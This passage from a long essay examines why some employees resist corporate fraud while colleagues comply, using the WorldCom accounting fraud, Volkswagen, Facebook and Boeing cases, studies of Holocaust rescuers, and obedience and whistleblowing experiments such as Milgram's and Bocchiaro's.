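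Headquarters got round nearly all of them. After Schneberger refused, Betty Vinson, an accountant in Yates's department, got the account number from a low-level analyst on his team by saying she had talked to Schneberger. She also booked the $50 million that Schneeman had refused to release. Daniel Renfroe, who worked under her, entered the $370 million, and later the $150 million that DiCicco had refused. Renfroe told the investigators that he did not remember the $150 million entry, and that large round-number requests were not unusual. Many staff accountants, some of them fully qualified, said they saw their job as simply entering numbers.

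Character may have had little to do with who refused. Those who refused were responsible for the accounts concerned and would have had to find the money when the bills came in, whereas Renfroe would not. Those who refused were also fairly senior, and at least two of them worked a long way from Clinton. Beresford and colleagues heard that employees feared for their jobs most in Mississippi, where WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers.

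Seniority did not always have this effect. Ronald Lomenzo, a senior vice-president, questioned the releases in voicemails and emails to Sullivan, but kept accepting his answer that the company had enough set aside overall. In the same period, Lomenzo was carrying out Sullivan's orders to inflate reported revenue, so he can be counted as a resister over the releases but a complying peer over revenue. In late 2000, Sullivan gave $20,000 of his own money to each of seven managers, including Lomenzo, with half of it in a cheque to the manager's spouse. The managers said he asked for nothing in return.

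Charles Wasserott, who managed the accruals for American calls, is just as hard to classify. At the end of 2000 he refused a last request to release $60 million to $70 million because the remaining accruals would not have covered the bills. Until then, however, he had also broken accounting rules by keeping spare reserves of his own to smooth the company's results, and he mainly objected that headquarters was using them up too fast. After his refusal, Myers and Yates stopped asking his group to release accruals. The next quarter they began recording running costs as investments instead.

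### Two managers given the same task

The best-matched resister and complier at WorldCom are Brian Higgins and his superior, Sanjeev Sethi. They worked in the group that tracked capital spending, which had to spread the false investments across the company's lines of business each quarter so that the published figures added up. Both men had worked out what was going on by the summer of 2001. In January 2002 Higgins refused to do the task again and told Sethi, "I will not be a part of it." He refused again in April, and both times Sethi did it himself. Sethi had doubts too, but he told the investigators he feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status.

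This is the clearest example in these cases of dependence on an employer keeping someone compliant, because the two men had much the same information and received the same order. However, the explanation is Sethi's own, and he gave it after the fraud had come out. Higgins also did not object consistently. He decided in the summer that the accounting was wrong, then started looking for another job, but still circulated a report that autumn containing $742 million of false investment. When the internal auditors asked for data, he left the false figures in and warned his superiors in capital letters that they were there, but he never went to the auditors himself.

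In the neighbouring department, which kept WorldCom's property records, refusal spread from one person to another. Employees there began sharing their concerns after the second false entry, in mid-2001, and by the following January nobody wanted to make the fourth. In April their manager, Mark Abide, refused on behalf of the department, although he had moved earlier false entries to accounts where the outside auditors were less likely to find them. A staff accountant refused to allocate the last $818 million to particular assets and objected when her managers looked for another analyst to do it. One of those managers had to do it himself.

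According to Beresford and colleagues, no WorldCom employee appears to have taken concerns about the accounts to internal audit before April 2002. Some thought it pointless because internal audit answered to Sullivan. The personnel department received two complaints about unethical accounting and acted on neither, and both employees left soon afterwards. WorldCom had a fair number of resisters at several ranks, but almost all of them went no further than refusing or complaining to a superior.

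### Cynthia Cooper and Betty Vinson

Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's vice-president of internal audit, got the fraud stopped. Her circumstances were remarkably similar to those of Vinson, who made many of the entries, although writers on business ethics often present the two as a contrast between courage and weakness.

Vinson joined WorldCom in 1996 as a mid-level accountant on $50,000 a year. According to a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by CFO, she was her family's main earner, had a young daughter, relied on the company's insurance and dreaded looking for work in middle age. A former colleague said she would "do anything you told her". Time's *Cynthia Cooper the Night Detective* recounts that Cooper grew up in Clinton and returned in 1991, divorced with a small daughter. She started the internal audit department in 1994 and was the sole earner for a husband and two children. The Tech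 Worker Handbook's *What was the whistleblower's path to coming forward?* adds that she was terrified of telling her parents what she had found, because they were so proud of the company.

Neither newness nor outside ties can explain why Vinson and Cooper acted differently. Neither woman was new, and Cooper had been at the company longer. Both had families to support in the same small job market. Both also had husbands who would have backed them, since Tom Vinson urged his wife to resign and Lance Cooper says he never asked his wife whether she was sure. Cooper's ties to the town were, if anything, a reason to keep quiet.

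Their work at the company is a better explanation. In October 2000 Yates told Vinson and her colleague Troy Normand that Sullivan wanted $828 million taken from reserves. They objected that this was not good accounting. Yates replied that he wasn't happy about it either, but that Myers had promised it would never happen again. Vinson and Normand made the transfer. On 26 October Vinson told Yates that she planned to resign. Sullivan then met her and Normand in his office, where he compared the company to an aircraft carrier with planes in the air and said they could leave once the planes had landed. He told them that nothing illegal had happened and that he would take full responsibility.

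Vinson stayed, and told herself that one of the country's most admired finance chiefs must know what he was doing. The order for the first quarter of 2001, to record $771 million of running costs as investment, seemed to her even harder to defend, but she could hardly threaten to resign a second time. She backdated the entries. Each time she made such entries, she hoped it would be the last. Accounting Today's *WorldCom Accountants Take Stand in Ebbers Trial* reported that she admitted at Ebbers's trial to pulling some numbers "out of the air". According to CBS News, she also said there that she would have lost her job if she had refused.

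According to the Journal's profile, Normand changed her mind in April 2002, when she worked out on the back of a financial plan that the false entries would have to continue at least until the end of the year. Vinson, Normand and Yates then told Myers that they would make no more. Ashforth and Anand's account of how corruption becomes routine fits the earlier quarters well, but after eighteen months of taking part in the fraud, the three stopped because they could no longer think of it as temporary.

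Nobody asked Cooper to falsify anything. Her job was to check other people's work, and she had no part in the fraud to defend. She could also collect evidence for weeks before she had to confront anyone. In March 2002 an executive in the wireless division told her that headquarters had taken $400 million from his reserves. Arthur Andersen told her there was no problem, and Sullivan angrily told her to back off. She cleared her personal belongings out of her office in case he fired her. She and her team kept working, at night and in secret, and one of them copied data onto discs in case somebody destroyed it. In June Sullivan asked her to delay the audit. She refused, and told the head of the board's audit committee what she had found.

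Even so, having the job of checking had not been enough a few months earlier. In December 2001 the same department received a chart that listed $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. Glyn Smith, one of Cooper's managers, emailed to ask what it covered. Nobody has established what answer he got. The audit report cut the figure to $174 million, with a footnote that this excluded line costs, among other things. The auditors said they were looking at operations rather than accounts. One admitted that the department did not want to seem to be digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

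By June the company had changed considerably, though the auditors' character had not. Enron had collapsed and brought Arthur Andersen into disrepute, the Securities and Exchange Commission had sent WorldCom an inquiry, Ebbers had resigned, and KPMG had replaced Andersen as outside auditor. When Cooper raised the false entries with KPMG's partner and a director, both encouraged her to continue. Vinson had faced her choice in October 2000, when Ebbers was still in charge, Andersen was satisfied, and Sullivan was in the room with her.

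A court sentenced Vinson to five months in prison and Normand to probation, according to Fox News' *Ex-WorldCom Accountant Vinson Gets 5 Months*. Cooper kept her job, and the company doubled her staff. But colleagues told Time that no senior executive had thanked her in person, and that some people who used to chat with her team by the coffee maker had stopped.

### Volkswagen, Facebook and Boeing

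Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. According to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017), the Californian regulator's deputy head confirmed to the journalist Jack Ewing that Stuart Johnson, who headed Volkswagen's environmental office in the United States, was the first person to tell the regulator about the software.

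Johnson can be compared with Oliver Schmidt, his former boss and predecessor in the job. Ewing's *Inside VW's campaign of trickery* describes an October 2014 call, with both men on the line, in which Volkswagen offered the regulators a software update instead of an honest explanation. In August 2015 the two men together asked to meet the same Californian official, according to a news report posted on Dailymotion. Johnson disclosed the cheating software that month. Schmidt reported to his superiors that the official was pleased with Volkswagen's attitude. The FBI arrested Schmidt while he was on holiday in Florida. His lawyer at first said that the case rested on a misunderstanding, but Schmidt later pleaded guilty.

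The Long Tail Pipe's *FBI alleges VW Executives were informed and approved of diesel cheat* (2017), a blog post that relies on a Reuters report, states that Schmidt and others told senior managers about the software and warned of possible indictments. He seems to have seen the legal danger clearly and treated it as something for Volkswagen to manage. Schmidt and Johnson had held the same post and dealt with the same official, so rank and role don't distinguish them. Johnson was an American working in his own country, while Schmidt had moved to a job at headquarters in Germany that March, so Schmidt's career may have depended more on the people he would have exposed, though this is a guess based on only two people. James Liang, an engineer who also pleaded guilty, is a less useful comparison because he had helped to develop the software.

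Ewing said the documents gave him the feeling that Johnson "always felt queasy". If so, Johnson put up with it for some time, though delay need not mean consent. Washington State University's *Silence can be golden for whistleblowers* summarises researchers' argument that a period of silence can make an eventual complaint more credible and help to hide who made it. Johnson was still in his post in November 2015, when the California Air Resources Board's *Defeat Device Screening* (2015) addressed him by his title, so Volkswagen had not removed him in the first weeks of the scandal.

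| Person and position | Time at the company | Outside ties | Was checking part of the job? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia Cooper, vice-president, WorldCom | 8 years, after earlier contract work | Sole earner; parents and home town proud of the company | Yes | Investigated; reported to the audit committee |
| Betty Vinson, senior manager, later director, WorldCom | 6 years | Chief earner; same local job market | No | Made false entries, then refused to make more |
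| Brian Higgins, manager, WorldCom | Not known | Looking for another job from mid-2001 | In part; his group approved capital spending | Complied at first, then refused twice |
| Sanjeev Sethi, Higgins's superior, WorldCom | Not known | Feared for his immigration status | In part, as for Higgins | Did the work that Higgins refused |
| Stuart Johnson, office head, Volkswagen | Not known; deputy head by 2014 | American, working in the United States | Yes, as contact for regulators | Told the Californian regulator |
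| Oliver Schmidt, Johnson's predecessor, Volkswagen | Not known | Career moved to German headquarters | Yes, as for Johnson | Warned superiors; did not tell the regulator |

Two employees accused Facebook of neglecting harm that its own staff had documented. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, worked on detecting fake activity and found governments using it to deceive their own citizens. She pressed managers to act. When Facebook dismissed her in 2020, after less than three years, she wrote a long internal memo. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked at other technology companies, stayed for about two years. Before leaving in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research, which she gave to the Securities and Exchange Commission and to journalists. Facebook rejected her account of its priorities. Both women worked on teams meant to find problems, although Zhang went well beyond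 her assigned tasks.

It is hard to say who complied at Facebook. The researchers whose papers Haugen copied had found the harm, written it up and recommended changes, then stayed at the company. Under the wide definition of whistleblowing, that counts as an internal report, though they did not become famous as Haugen did.

In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a former naval officer and a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned the head of the programme that exhausted and hurried workers were making mistakes, and urged him to stop production. Boeing continued production, and Pierson retired. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within the next year, but investigators traced the crashes mainly to flight-control software, a different problem from the one Pierson had warned about. He had already had a naval career and could afford to retire, while the managers who stayed perhaps could not. We cannot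 say more without knowing who else at the factory shared his fears.

### Interviews with whistleblowers

Pairs like Higgins and Sethi are rare, so some researchers have studied larger groups. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe compared whistleblowers with employees who had seen wrongdoing at work and kept silent. They found almost no social or demographic differences between the two groups. That counts against any simple theory based on age, sex or education, although the groups may still have differed in their values or in what each person had been asked to do.

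C. Fred Alford, a political theorist, listened at length to whistleblowers, many of whom had lost careers, homes and marriages. In *Whistleblowers* (2001), he reported that many did not remember deciding. They felt they had no choice, because they could not have lived with themselves otherwise. Cooper said something similar when reporters called, "I'm not a hero. I'm just doing my job."

If this is accurate, models in which an employee weighs benefits against drawbacks describe such people poorly. But Vinson also felt that she had no choice. The person close to her who spoke to the Journal said she felt trapped when the second order came, and Vinson testified that she would have lost her job if she had refused. Because resisters and complying peers share this feeling, it cannot explain why they acted differently. Perhaps the resisters could not picture themselves going along, while Vinson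 could not picture herself unemployed. Alford could not test this because he had no comparable group of colleagues who stayed silent.

### People who rescued Jews

The largest study to compare resisters with similar people who did not resist was of people who hid or helped Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe, not of employees. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed several hundred of these rescuers and a smaller group of non-rescuers of similar age, sex and education from the same areas. *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) traces the difference largely to upbringing. Rescuers more often remembered parents who seldom hit them, explained rules, and taught them that they had a duty to care for everyone, including people of other religions. The Oliners argued that children raised this way grew up ready to feel responsible for strangers.

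Federico Varese and Meir Yaish went back to the same interviews with a different question. In *The importance of being asked*, they complain that scholars who explain rescue by motives admit that opportunity and information also mattered, but never work out how. *Altruism*, an earlier version of that article, describes two problems that would stop even a willing person. They might not know how to help, and a stranger asking for shelter might be an informer, so helping the wrong person could be disastrous. A direct request from someone in need solved the first problem. Rescuers solved the second by helping people they already knew or people sent by a trusted go-between. Varese and Yaish conclude that people are capable of more altruism than they are seen to practise, and that more people might be helped if those in need and those willing to help could find one another more easily.

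People in hiding did not ask for help at random. They had every reason to approach neighbours known for kindness, so part of the apparent effect of being asked may be an effect of character, and to that extent the Oliners could be right. This means the interviews cannot fully separate the two effects. Both explanations may well be true of the same people, with character affecting who was asked as well as how they answered. But upbringing alone would not easily explain why some districts were more helpful than others. A Gresham College lecture by the historian Mary Fulbrook (2026) describes how local power structures and a sense of community shaped what non-Jews did, and parents who explained rules almost certainly lived in the less helpful districts too.

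Rescue resembles refusal at work in some ways: many people knew, few acted, and those few needed secrecy and someone they could trust. If Time's account is correct, Cooper's investigation also began after someone brought her a problem. The wireless executive needed help and knew it was Cooper's job to give it.

The two groups differ in other ways. Rescuers risked their lives and often their families' lives, sometimes for years, for a person who came to them for help, whereas accountants at WorldCom risked their salaries for shareholders they would never meet. Most rescuers had taken no part in the persecution, but employees who discover a fraud have often already helped with it. At a company, the direct request also usually comes from the person who wants the wrong done. Myers and Yates went from office to office asking people by name, while nobody who stood to lose money appealed to Vinson.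 If direct requests are as powerful as Varese and Yaish believe, they help explain compliance as much as rescue.

### Hindsight and fame

All these accounts date from after the outcome was known. According to Time's profile of Cooper, she questioned professors after the bell, washed her tricycle so that she could sell it to buy a bicycle, and lifted weights to become a better waitress. These stories may be true. But according to Vinson's profile, she kept lists for the shops and for the clothes she wore to work, taught Sunday school, and worked on the accounts until midnight. If she had exposed the fraud, her lists would have been an equally good sign of a conscientious character.

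People also remember events in a neater order than they happened. Vinson's profile, which relies on a person close to her, dates the start of her troubles to October 2000, as she did in court. Beresford and colleagues report that she obtained Schneberger's account number in April 2000 and soon afterwards booked the entry that Schneeman had refused. They could question her only about accounting procedures, so they did not hear her side. If they are right, by the time Vinson was shocked in October, she had already helped headquarters get around two colleagues who had refused.

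It is uncertain what prompted Cooper's audit. Time calls it a fluke and traces it to the wireless executive. Other employees told the investigators that the capital spending audit began early because Abide had sent the auditors an article about a former employee's complaints, but Cooper denied this was the trigger. Beresford and colleagues also list the regulator's inquiry, doubts left over from the 2001 audit, and Sullivan's abuse of Cooper during the wireless dispute, without choosing between the explanations. The people involved could not agree within a year on why they had acted, so interviews held forty years after a war deserve some caution as evidence of what rescuers' parents were like.

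Almost all rescuers said they were not heroes and had done what they should have done, according to Echoes & Reflections' *Those Who Dared to Rescue* (2021), a handout for schools. It adds that rescuers did not overthink their choices. This is hard to reconcile with Varese and Yaish's account, in which rescuers had to judge whether a caller was an informer. After decades of being honoured, rescuers may have learned to leave their hesitation out of their stories.

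Resisters' fame also depends on whether they succeed. Schneberger refused two years before Cooper's audit, when nobody important supported him, and few people outside the case have heard of him. DiCicco refused more than once, the last time to Sullivan directly. Since neither refusal stopped the fraud, no magazine looked into their childhoods. Any list of well-known resisters therefore over-represents people who could take their evidence to a body such as an audit committee or a regulator. The Oliners' sample of rescuers has a similar bias, because it came largely from people recognised by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and recognition usually required a survivor to testify.

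Documents written at the time are the best evidence that someone objected, because after a scandal everyone has a motive to remember objecting. Some of the refusals at WorldCom rest mainly on the word of the person who refused, but Brabbs's is recorded in an email. He wrote to Myers in October 2000, when the company was still defending its share price and no investigation was in sight, that he could not substantiate the $33.6 million and that headquarters should either support the entry or reverse it. Yates's reply to Myers, which was mostly about protecting themselves, also survives.

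## Experiments that give people a chance to refuse

An experimenter can avoid the problems of memory and fame by making the same improper request to a hundred people and recording what each of them does. According to *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), an experiment counts as a study of whistleblowing only if participants can see something wrong, belong to the same organisation as the person responsible, and can tell someone who could correct it. In classic obedience experiments, participants can stop but have nobody to complain to.

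### Recruiting friends for a harmful study

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) reports an experiment at a university in Amsterdam that met all three conditions. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then said he had kept six people in Rome in isolation, unable to see or hear. All had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked him to stop, but he had carried on because stopping would have spoiled his data. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains some scientists thought were more sensitive, and he needed a message from each student to persuade the people they had just named to take part. He added that there might be more paid work of this kind later, and that a university committee had not yet approved the study and wanted to hear from students.

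He left the student alone for three minutes to think. Then he led them to a room with a computer and told them to use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb" and to leave out the harmful effects. He went away for another seven minutes. The room also had a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to the committee. A student only had to tick a box and post the form, without giving a name.

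Of the 149 students in the final sample, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and reported nothing. Another 21 (14.1%) refused to write it but did not report the study, and 14 (9.4%) reported the study. Of those 14, nine had written the message and only five had refused. In all, 123 students (83%) wrote the message, as the experimenter wanted.

The nine who did both are hard to classify because they helped recruit their friends but also gave the committee a reason to stop the study, like an accountant who makes a false entry and then calls the regulator. Most of those who refused did nothing more. The experimenter noticed that they usually decided in the first room, then avoided conversation and eye contact and showed little interest in their surroundings. Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that they may not have realized they could do more than refuse. In terms of the four steps from noticing to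 acting, they accepted responsibility but stopped looking for responses once they had found one.

A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and predicted what they would do. Only 3.6% said they would obey, while 31.9% said they would refuse and 64.5% said they would report it. They expected less of other students, but still thought only 18.8% would obey. So most people who are sure they would have spoken up at Theranos or WorldCom are probably wrong, though there is no way to tell which ones.

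It's less clear that the 114 knew they were doing wrong. The committee had not yet ruled, and a student could reasonably have thought that it would block anything dangerous. Bocchiaro and colleagues deliberately left this ambiguous to see whether anyone would question it. But even the committee's approval would not have made it right to hide the risks from friends, and some students objected to hiding them. One said that "leaving out the negative info was unacceptable to me". Those who obeyed tended to attribute their choice to the experimenter, with remarks such as "It was expected of me, that's why I continued".

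### Why the search for a resister's personality came up empty

Bocchiaro and colleagues gave the students one questionnaire on six broad personality traits, including honesty-humility, and another on how they weigh their own gains against other people's. Neither questionnaire distinguished those who obeyed from those who refused or reported, and neither did gender or churchgoing. Whistleblowers were somewhat more likely to believe in a transcendent reality, but the pattern was weak, and one such result is not surprising among so many comparisons.

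Fischer (2023) argues in *Personality and Whistleblowing* that results like these do not show that personality is irrelevant, because its effects are likely to be small and the studies too small to detect them. A rough calculation supports him. With 14 whistleblowers and 114 obedient students, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a trait only if it were about 0.8 standard deviations, meaning that the average whistleblower outscored nearly four-fifths of the obedient students. Few personality differences are that large. Bocchiaro and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested a sample of more than 250, but at the same rate of reporting, 250 students would include only about 24 whistleblowers.

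They also handed out the questionnaires after the students had made their decisions. Someone who has just written a misleading message to friends may describe their own honesty differently from someone who has just refused. The timing could therefore hide a real difference between the two groups or create a false one.

### Two people who refuse first

Students responded very differently to the same request when they were not alone. In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) repeated the request in Palermo with 600 students, a hundred in each of six conditions. To make the wrongdoing more obvious, they had the experimenter plan to isolate people for 72 hours and say that he would put his career ahead of someone's safety if he had to weigh the two. The researchers recorded only whether students refused.

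| What the student faced | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| The request, with no other student present | 21% |
| The same, plus news that other students had refused | 26% |
| The same, after turning down another professor's improper request | 42% |
| The same, plus a demand to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| The same, with two other students present who refused | 76% |
| Only a written description, and a question about what they would do | 86% |

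The two other students were women working for the researchers. One told the experimenter that his plan was "totally wrong" and offered to return her payment. The other called his research methods unethical. Both kept refusing as they sat beside the participant during the writing period. With these two allies, the share of participants who refused rose from 21% to 76%.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also measured right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to established authority, hostility towards people whom authorities target, and attachment to convention. Students who refused scored lower on average, by about a third of a standard deviation. So disposition did predict refusal in this study, which had a larger sample and measured a trait closely related to obedience. But the effect of the allies was much bigger. By the researchers' estimates, a student's authoritarianism score would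 have to fall by about 63 points to raise the odds of refusal as much as the two allies did, and scores in the sample ranged only from 0 to 48. The comparison slightly favours the situation over personality, because researchers can make a situation as strong as they like but can't change the participants' personalities.

Hearing that others had refused made little difference. The experimenter told students that some people had turned him down, including the one just before them, and a note on the computer screen repeated it. Refusals rose by only five percentage points, which could easily be chance. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest that the news was less vivid than seeing somebody refuse, and that nobody was there to disapprove if the student obeyed. This matches what happened at WorldCom. Betty Vinson presumably knew that two colleagues in other offices had refused, but she still helped headquarters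 get around them. She stopped in April 2002, when the two men she worked most closely with also stopped.

Some of those who refused alongside the two women were not acting on principle. One said, "I was much affected by them", and would otherwise have written the message. Their motives make no difference to the potential victims, but they do mean that having an ally explains the second and third refusals better than the first. Somebody still has to refuse first, and in Palermo about one student in five refused with nobody else there.

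The other conditions also increased refusals, largely for reasons other than conscience. One student thought the isolation research was valuable but refused because of the long meetings. In another condition, a professor who was supposedly lending the room first asked for help with a false complaint against a colleague. Nearly everyone refused, and those who did were then twice as likely to refuse the experimenter's request. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo attribute this to a wish to be consistent, though participants may also have become suspicious after meeting two dishonest academics in ten minutes. If Bocchiaro and Zimbardo are right, an employee who refuses something small should find it easier to refuse something larger later, which is the reverse of the gradual slide that Ashforth and Anand describe.

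### Allies in Milgram's experiment and on a television set

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest voltage. In a less-known variation, two people posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and 90% of the real participants then also defied the experimenter, according to Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's summary. The effect of allies who refuse openly is probably real, since these results and the Palermo ones came from quite different tasks about half a century apart.

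In a French experiment, most people kept obeying orders even after someone else objected. The experiment adapted Milgram's procedure for television. Contestants believed they were on the pilot of a game show, and the host, a well-known weather presenter, ordered them to give another player shocks of up to 460 volts for wrong answers. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) reports that 81% of contestants went to the end in the standard version. In another version, a production assistant rushed on stage at 120 volts and called for the game to stop because it was immoral. The host ignored the assistant and carried on, and 74% of contestants still went to the end.

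The assistant may have had a fair-sized effect that was undetectable with only 19 people in that version and 32 in the standard one. But the effect might also be weaker because the assistant was not a fellow contestant facing the same choice, and because contestants saw the host overrule the objection and suffer nothing for it. In Palermo, the two women stayed in the room and kept refusing. An employee would see a similar difference between having a colleague who refuses the same order and watching someone from another department complain and get nowhere. The second situation was common at Theranos, though Cheung and Shultz had the first kind of ally in each other.

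### Agreeable and conscientious people

Eight months after the game show, Bègue and colleagues telephoned contestants and asked about their personality and politics. The 66 who took part thought they were answering an unrelated opinion poll. More conscientious and more agreeable people had given stronger shocks (correlations of 0.34 and 0.26). Extraversion, openness and neuroticism had no clear relationship with the shocks. People who placed themselves further left politically had given weaker shocks.

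Bègue and colleagues had predicted the results for agreeableness and conscientiousness. By stopping, agreeable contestants would have upset the host, who stood next to them in the studio. Conscientious people keep to rules and finish what they start. Most employers look for these qualities when hiring. Betty Vinson, who would do anything she was told and kept lists for everything, fits the description, but Cynthia Cooper was probably no less conscientious than Vinson.

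The sample of sixty-six people is small, and because most contestants went to the end, the correlations depend largely on the few who stopped. Judging by the published percentages, about sixteen of the people Bègue and colleagues tried to reach had stopped. The plausible range for the agreeableness correlation is 0.03 to 0.47, so the trait might matter a good deal or hardly at all. That correlation would also fail a stricter test that allowed for the number of traits examined, while the one for conscientiousness would do better. The finding that politically active women gave weaker shocks, but politically active men did not, is weak evidence because it comes from splitting the sample into two groups of about thirty.

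Another weakness is that the contestants described their personalities eight months after the experiment, when they had already learned something uncomfortable about themselves. Bègue and colleagues reply that such traits are fairly stable and that any effect of the experiment would have faded by then. That is reasonable, but nobody measured the contestants' personalities beforehand, so it remains an assumption.

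The Amsterdam students who obeyed were no more agreeable or conscientious than the others. This does not really contradict the studio result, because Bocchiaro and colleagues used a different questionnaire and could have missed effects of this size. The tasks also differed. The students were asked to write a cheerful message alone in a room, while a presenter told the studio participants to continue as a man screamed. Agreeableness might matter more in the studio, where the person giving the orders is present.

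### Thefts staged in front of witnesses

Researchers who study moral courage usually leave out the authority figure. They stage a wrong that doesn't involve the participant and see who steps in. In one pair of studies, psychologists first described a theft in a written story, then staged the same theft in front of people who thought it was real.

People who read the story said how willing they would be to intervene, and their answers were related to self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities), moral disengagement and social anxiety. None of these three traits predicted what people did when the theft took place in front of them. The only trait that did was beneficiary sensitivity, a tendency to notice and be troubled by injustices that benefit oneself. This result may be due to chance, since many traits were tested, and it is odd because witnesses to a theft gain nothing from it. Employees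 do sometimes gain from their company's fraud through salary and shares, so the trait might matter more at work, but these studies did not test that.

Baumert and colleagues found in their diary study that self-efficacy and moral disengagement did predict intervention in daily life. This result may differ from that of the staged theft because the diaries, like the written story, relied on self-reports. A person who feels capable may remember or describe a mild remark as an intervention. Character may also matter more in everyday situations, where someone who objects to a neighbour's littering can choose when to speak, than in a sudden crime such as a theft, where a bystander has seconds to react. The diary researchers did at least measure personality before the events, which none of the obedience experiments above did.

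Emotion may explain more than traits. Halmburger, Baumert and Schmitt (2015), in *Anger as driving factor of moral courage in comparison with guilt*, used several methods to compare anger with guilt and general mood, and identified anger as the emotion that drives people to act. In the 2026 comparison of morally courageous people with a reference group, the courageous were also quicker to anger. If anger moves people to act, that might help explain why frauds that build up slowly meet so little resistance, since no single step is outrageous enough. But anger fades, and an employee who reports a company may need to keep going for a year or more. Cheung kept spreadsheets, and Cooper gathered evidence at night for weeks. The anger that makes someone shout at a thief may not sustain them through that kind of work.

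### Why colleagues who complied resent the one who refused

If allies matter so much, a resister's chances depend on how colleagues react. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, found that people's reactions vary with whether they have already complied themselves. In the first of their four studies, participants agreed to make a speech against their own opinions, then learned about someone who had refused on principle. They disliked the refuser, while people who had not been involved preferred the refuser to someone who had gone along.

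*Do-gooder derogation* (2011) describes another of the four studies, in which participants judged a supposed earlier participant who had been asked to pick a burglar from a set of suspects. The evidence pointed to the only Black man. In one version, the earlier participant accused him. In another, the earlier participant refused to choose and called the task "offensive". Participants who had not done the task themselves liked the person who refused, but those who had first accused the Black suspect disliked that person.

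Monin and colleagues found that people who had complied disliked the rebel because they expected him to look down on them. They disliked him less if they had a chance to affirm their own worth. Later experiments ruled out the possibility that they were only trying to look good to the researchers, or had simply stuck to a first impression that the task was harmless. Those experiments also suggested that people resented both the moral stance and the act of rebelling. In an interview for Buzzsaw's *Do-gooder derogation and the competition to be moral*, Monin said that whistleblowers, by speaking up, imply that those who stayed silent "failed to do their moral duty".

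This makes it harder for a resister to find allies. The colleagues who can best confirm the story are those who handled the same documents or ran the same tests. By the time someone objects, most of them have already complied, which gives them the strongest reason to resent being asked for evidence. People elsewhere in the company, or outside it, may admire the resister but know nothing first-hand. Wellman and colleagues note that scholars disagree about how people react to moral objection, and that research on punishment predicts approval because objecting reaffirms the group's shared values. Resentment and approval can both occur if the approval comes mainly from people who took no part in the wrongdoing.

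The timing of an objection should therefore matter a great deal. In Palermo the two women objected before the participant had written anything, so the participant could join them without admitting any fault. These experiments did not test whether allies help someone who has already complied, which is the more usual position at work. Monin's results suggest that allies would help less in that case. An employee who objects at the first meeting about a plan may find more support than one who objects a year into it, even if the later objector has much better evidence.

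Colleagues don't always resent a resister. In WorldCom's property records department, employees who had already dealt with false entries began to share their worries and ended up refusing together. Perhaps they could do this because they had all been involved, so nobody's refusal was a reproach to the others. A resister who says "I should have said something in March too" may threaten colleagues less than one who was right from the start. This is a guess based on one department, but it fits the finding that people tolerate a rebel better when they feel secure about themselves. Monin and colleagues also measured how much people liked a stranger, and someone can dislike a colleague and still tell an investigator the truth.

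### How refusing at work differs

The Amsterdam students risked almost nothing. They could leave at any time without penalty, the experimenter was out of the room while they decided, and anyone who wanted to report him could do so anonymously in under a minute. Employees have far more to lose, so laboratory experiments might overstate resistance. Some researchers have tried to add a penalty for resisting. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe an economic game in which a "manager" can break the law to enrich everyone in the organisation at the public's expense, and participants who blow the whistle lose money. They lose only part of a small payment, though, which is much less serious than losing a career.

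However, the share of students who reported the study, 9.4%, is lower than surveys of employees usually find. Employees may exaggerate, and some of the wrongdoing they see is more clearly wrong than the experimenter's request. They also have more time. A student had about ten minutes alone to decide, whereas an employee can think it over at the weekend, ask a spouse, check the rules and try again next month. Watching Cheung or Rosendorff for only ten minutes after they first saw a problem would have revealed very little about what they would eventually do.

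More time does not always make people more likely to resist, though. Vinson used some of her eighteen months to talk herself into carrying on. Time also allows a company to ask for a little more each quarter. The Amsterdam request came all at once, and while the shocks in Milgram's procedure increase step by step, they do so within a single session. Participants in neither study had to defend the previous year's conduct to an auditor.

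The experiments also mostly leave out colleagues. The participants owed the experimenter no loyalty and would not have to work with him the next day. The people at risk were friends the participants had named, which should have made refusing easier than at WorldCom, where the victims were strangers.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows how much refusal rates depend on the design. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he made a mistake. They designed the situation to encourage defiance, though quitting cost participants money. Only 30% followed the orders to the end, compared with 76.5% who obeyed in another experiment and 79% among the Palermo students who faced the request alone. Because the rates vary so much with the design, none of them can be used to estimate how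 many employees would go along with a fraud.

Experiments also leave three of the four main explanations largely untested. Students in a laboratory all have the same low rank, have all just arrived, and do not depend on the experimenter for a living, so researchers cannot compare juniors with seniors, newcomers with veterans, or people with and without somewhere else to go. In Amsterdam and Palermo, roughly four out of five of those who faced the request alone did as they were told, even though they were all new and free to leave, so newness and independence are probably not enough by themselves to make people refuse.

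## Surveys of what employees say they would do and what they did

Unlike experimenters who work with students, survey researchers can question people of every rank and length of service. They can also reach employees who saw wrongdoing but did not act, who seldom appear in case histories. Employees who have actually seen wrongdoing are hard to find, however, since few companies want to help. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) reports that one pair of researchers needed four years to find and contact 127 whistleblowers. Most researchers therefore describe an imaginary case and ask people what they would do.

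### Answers to imaginary cases

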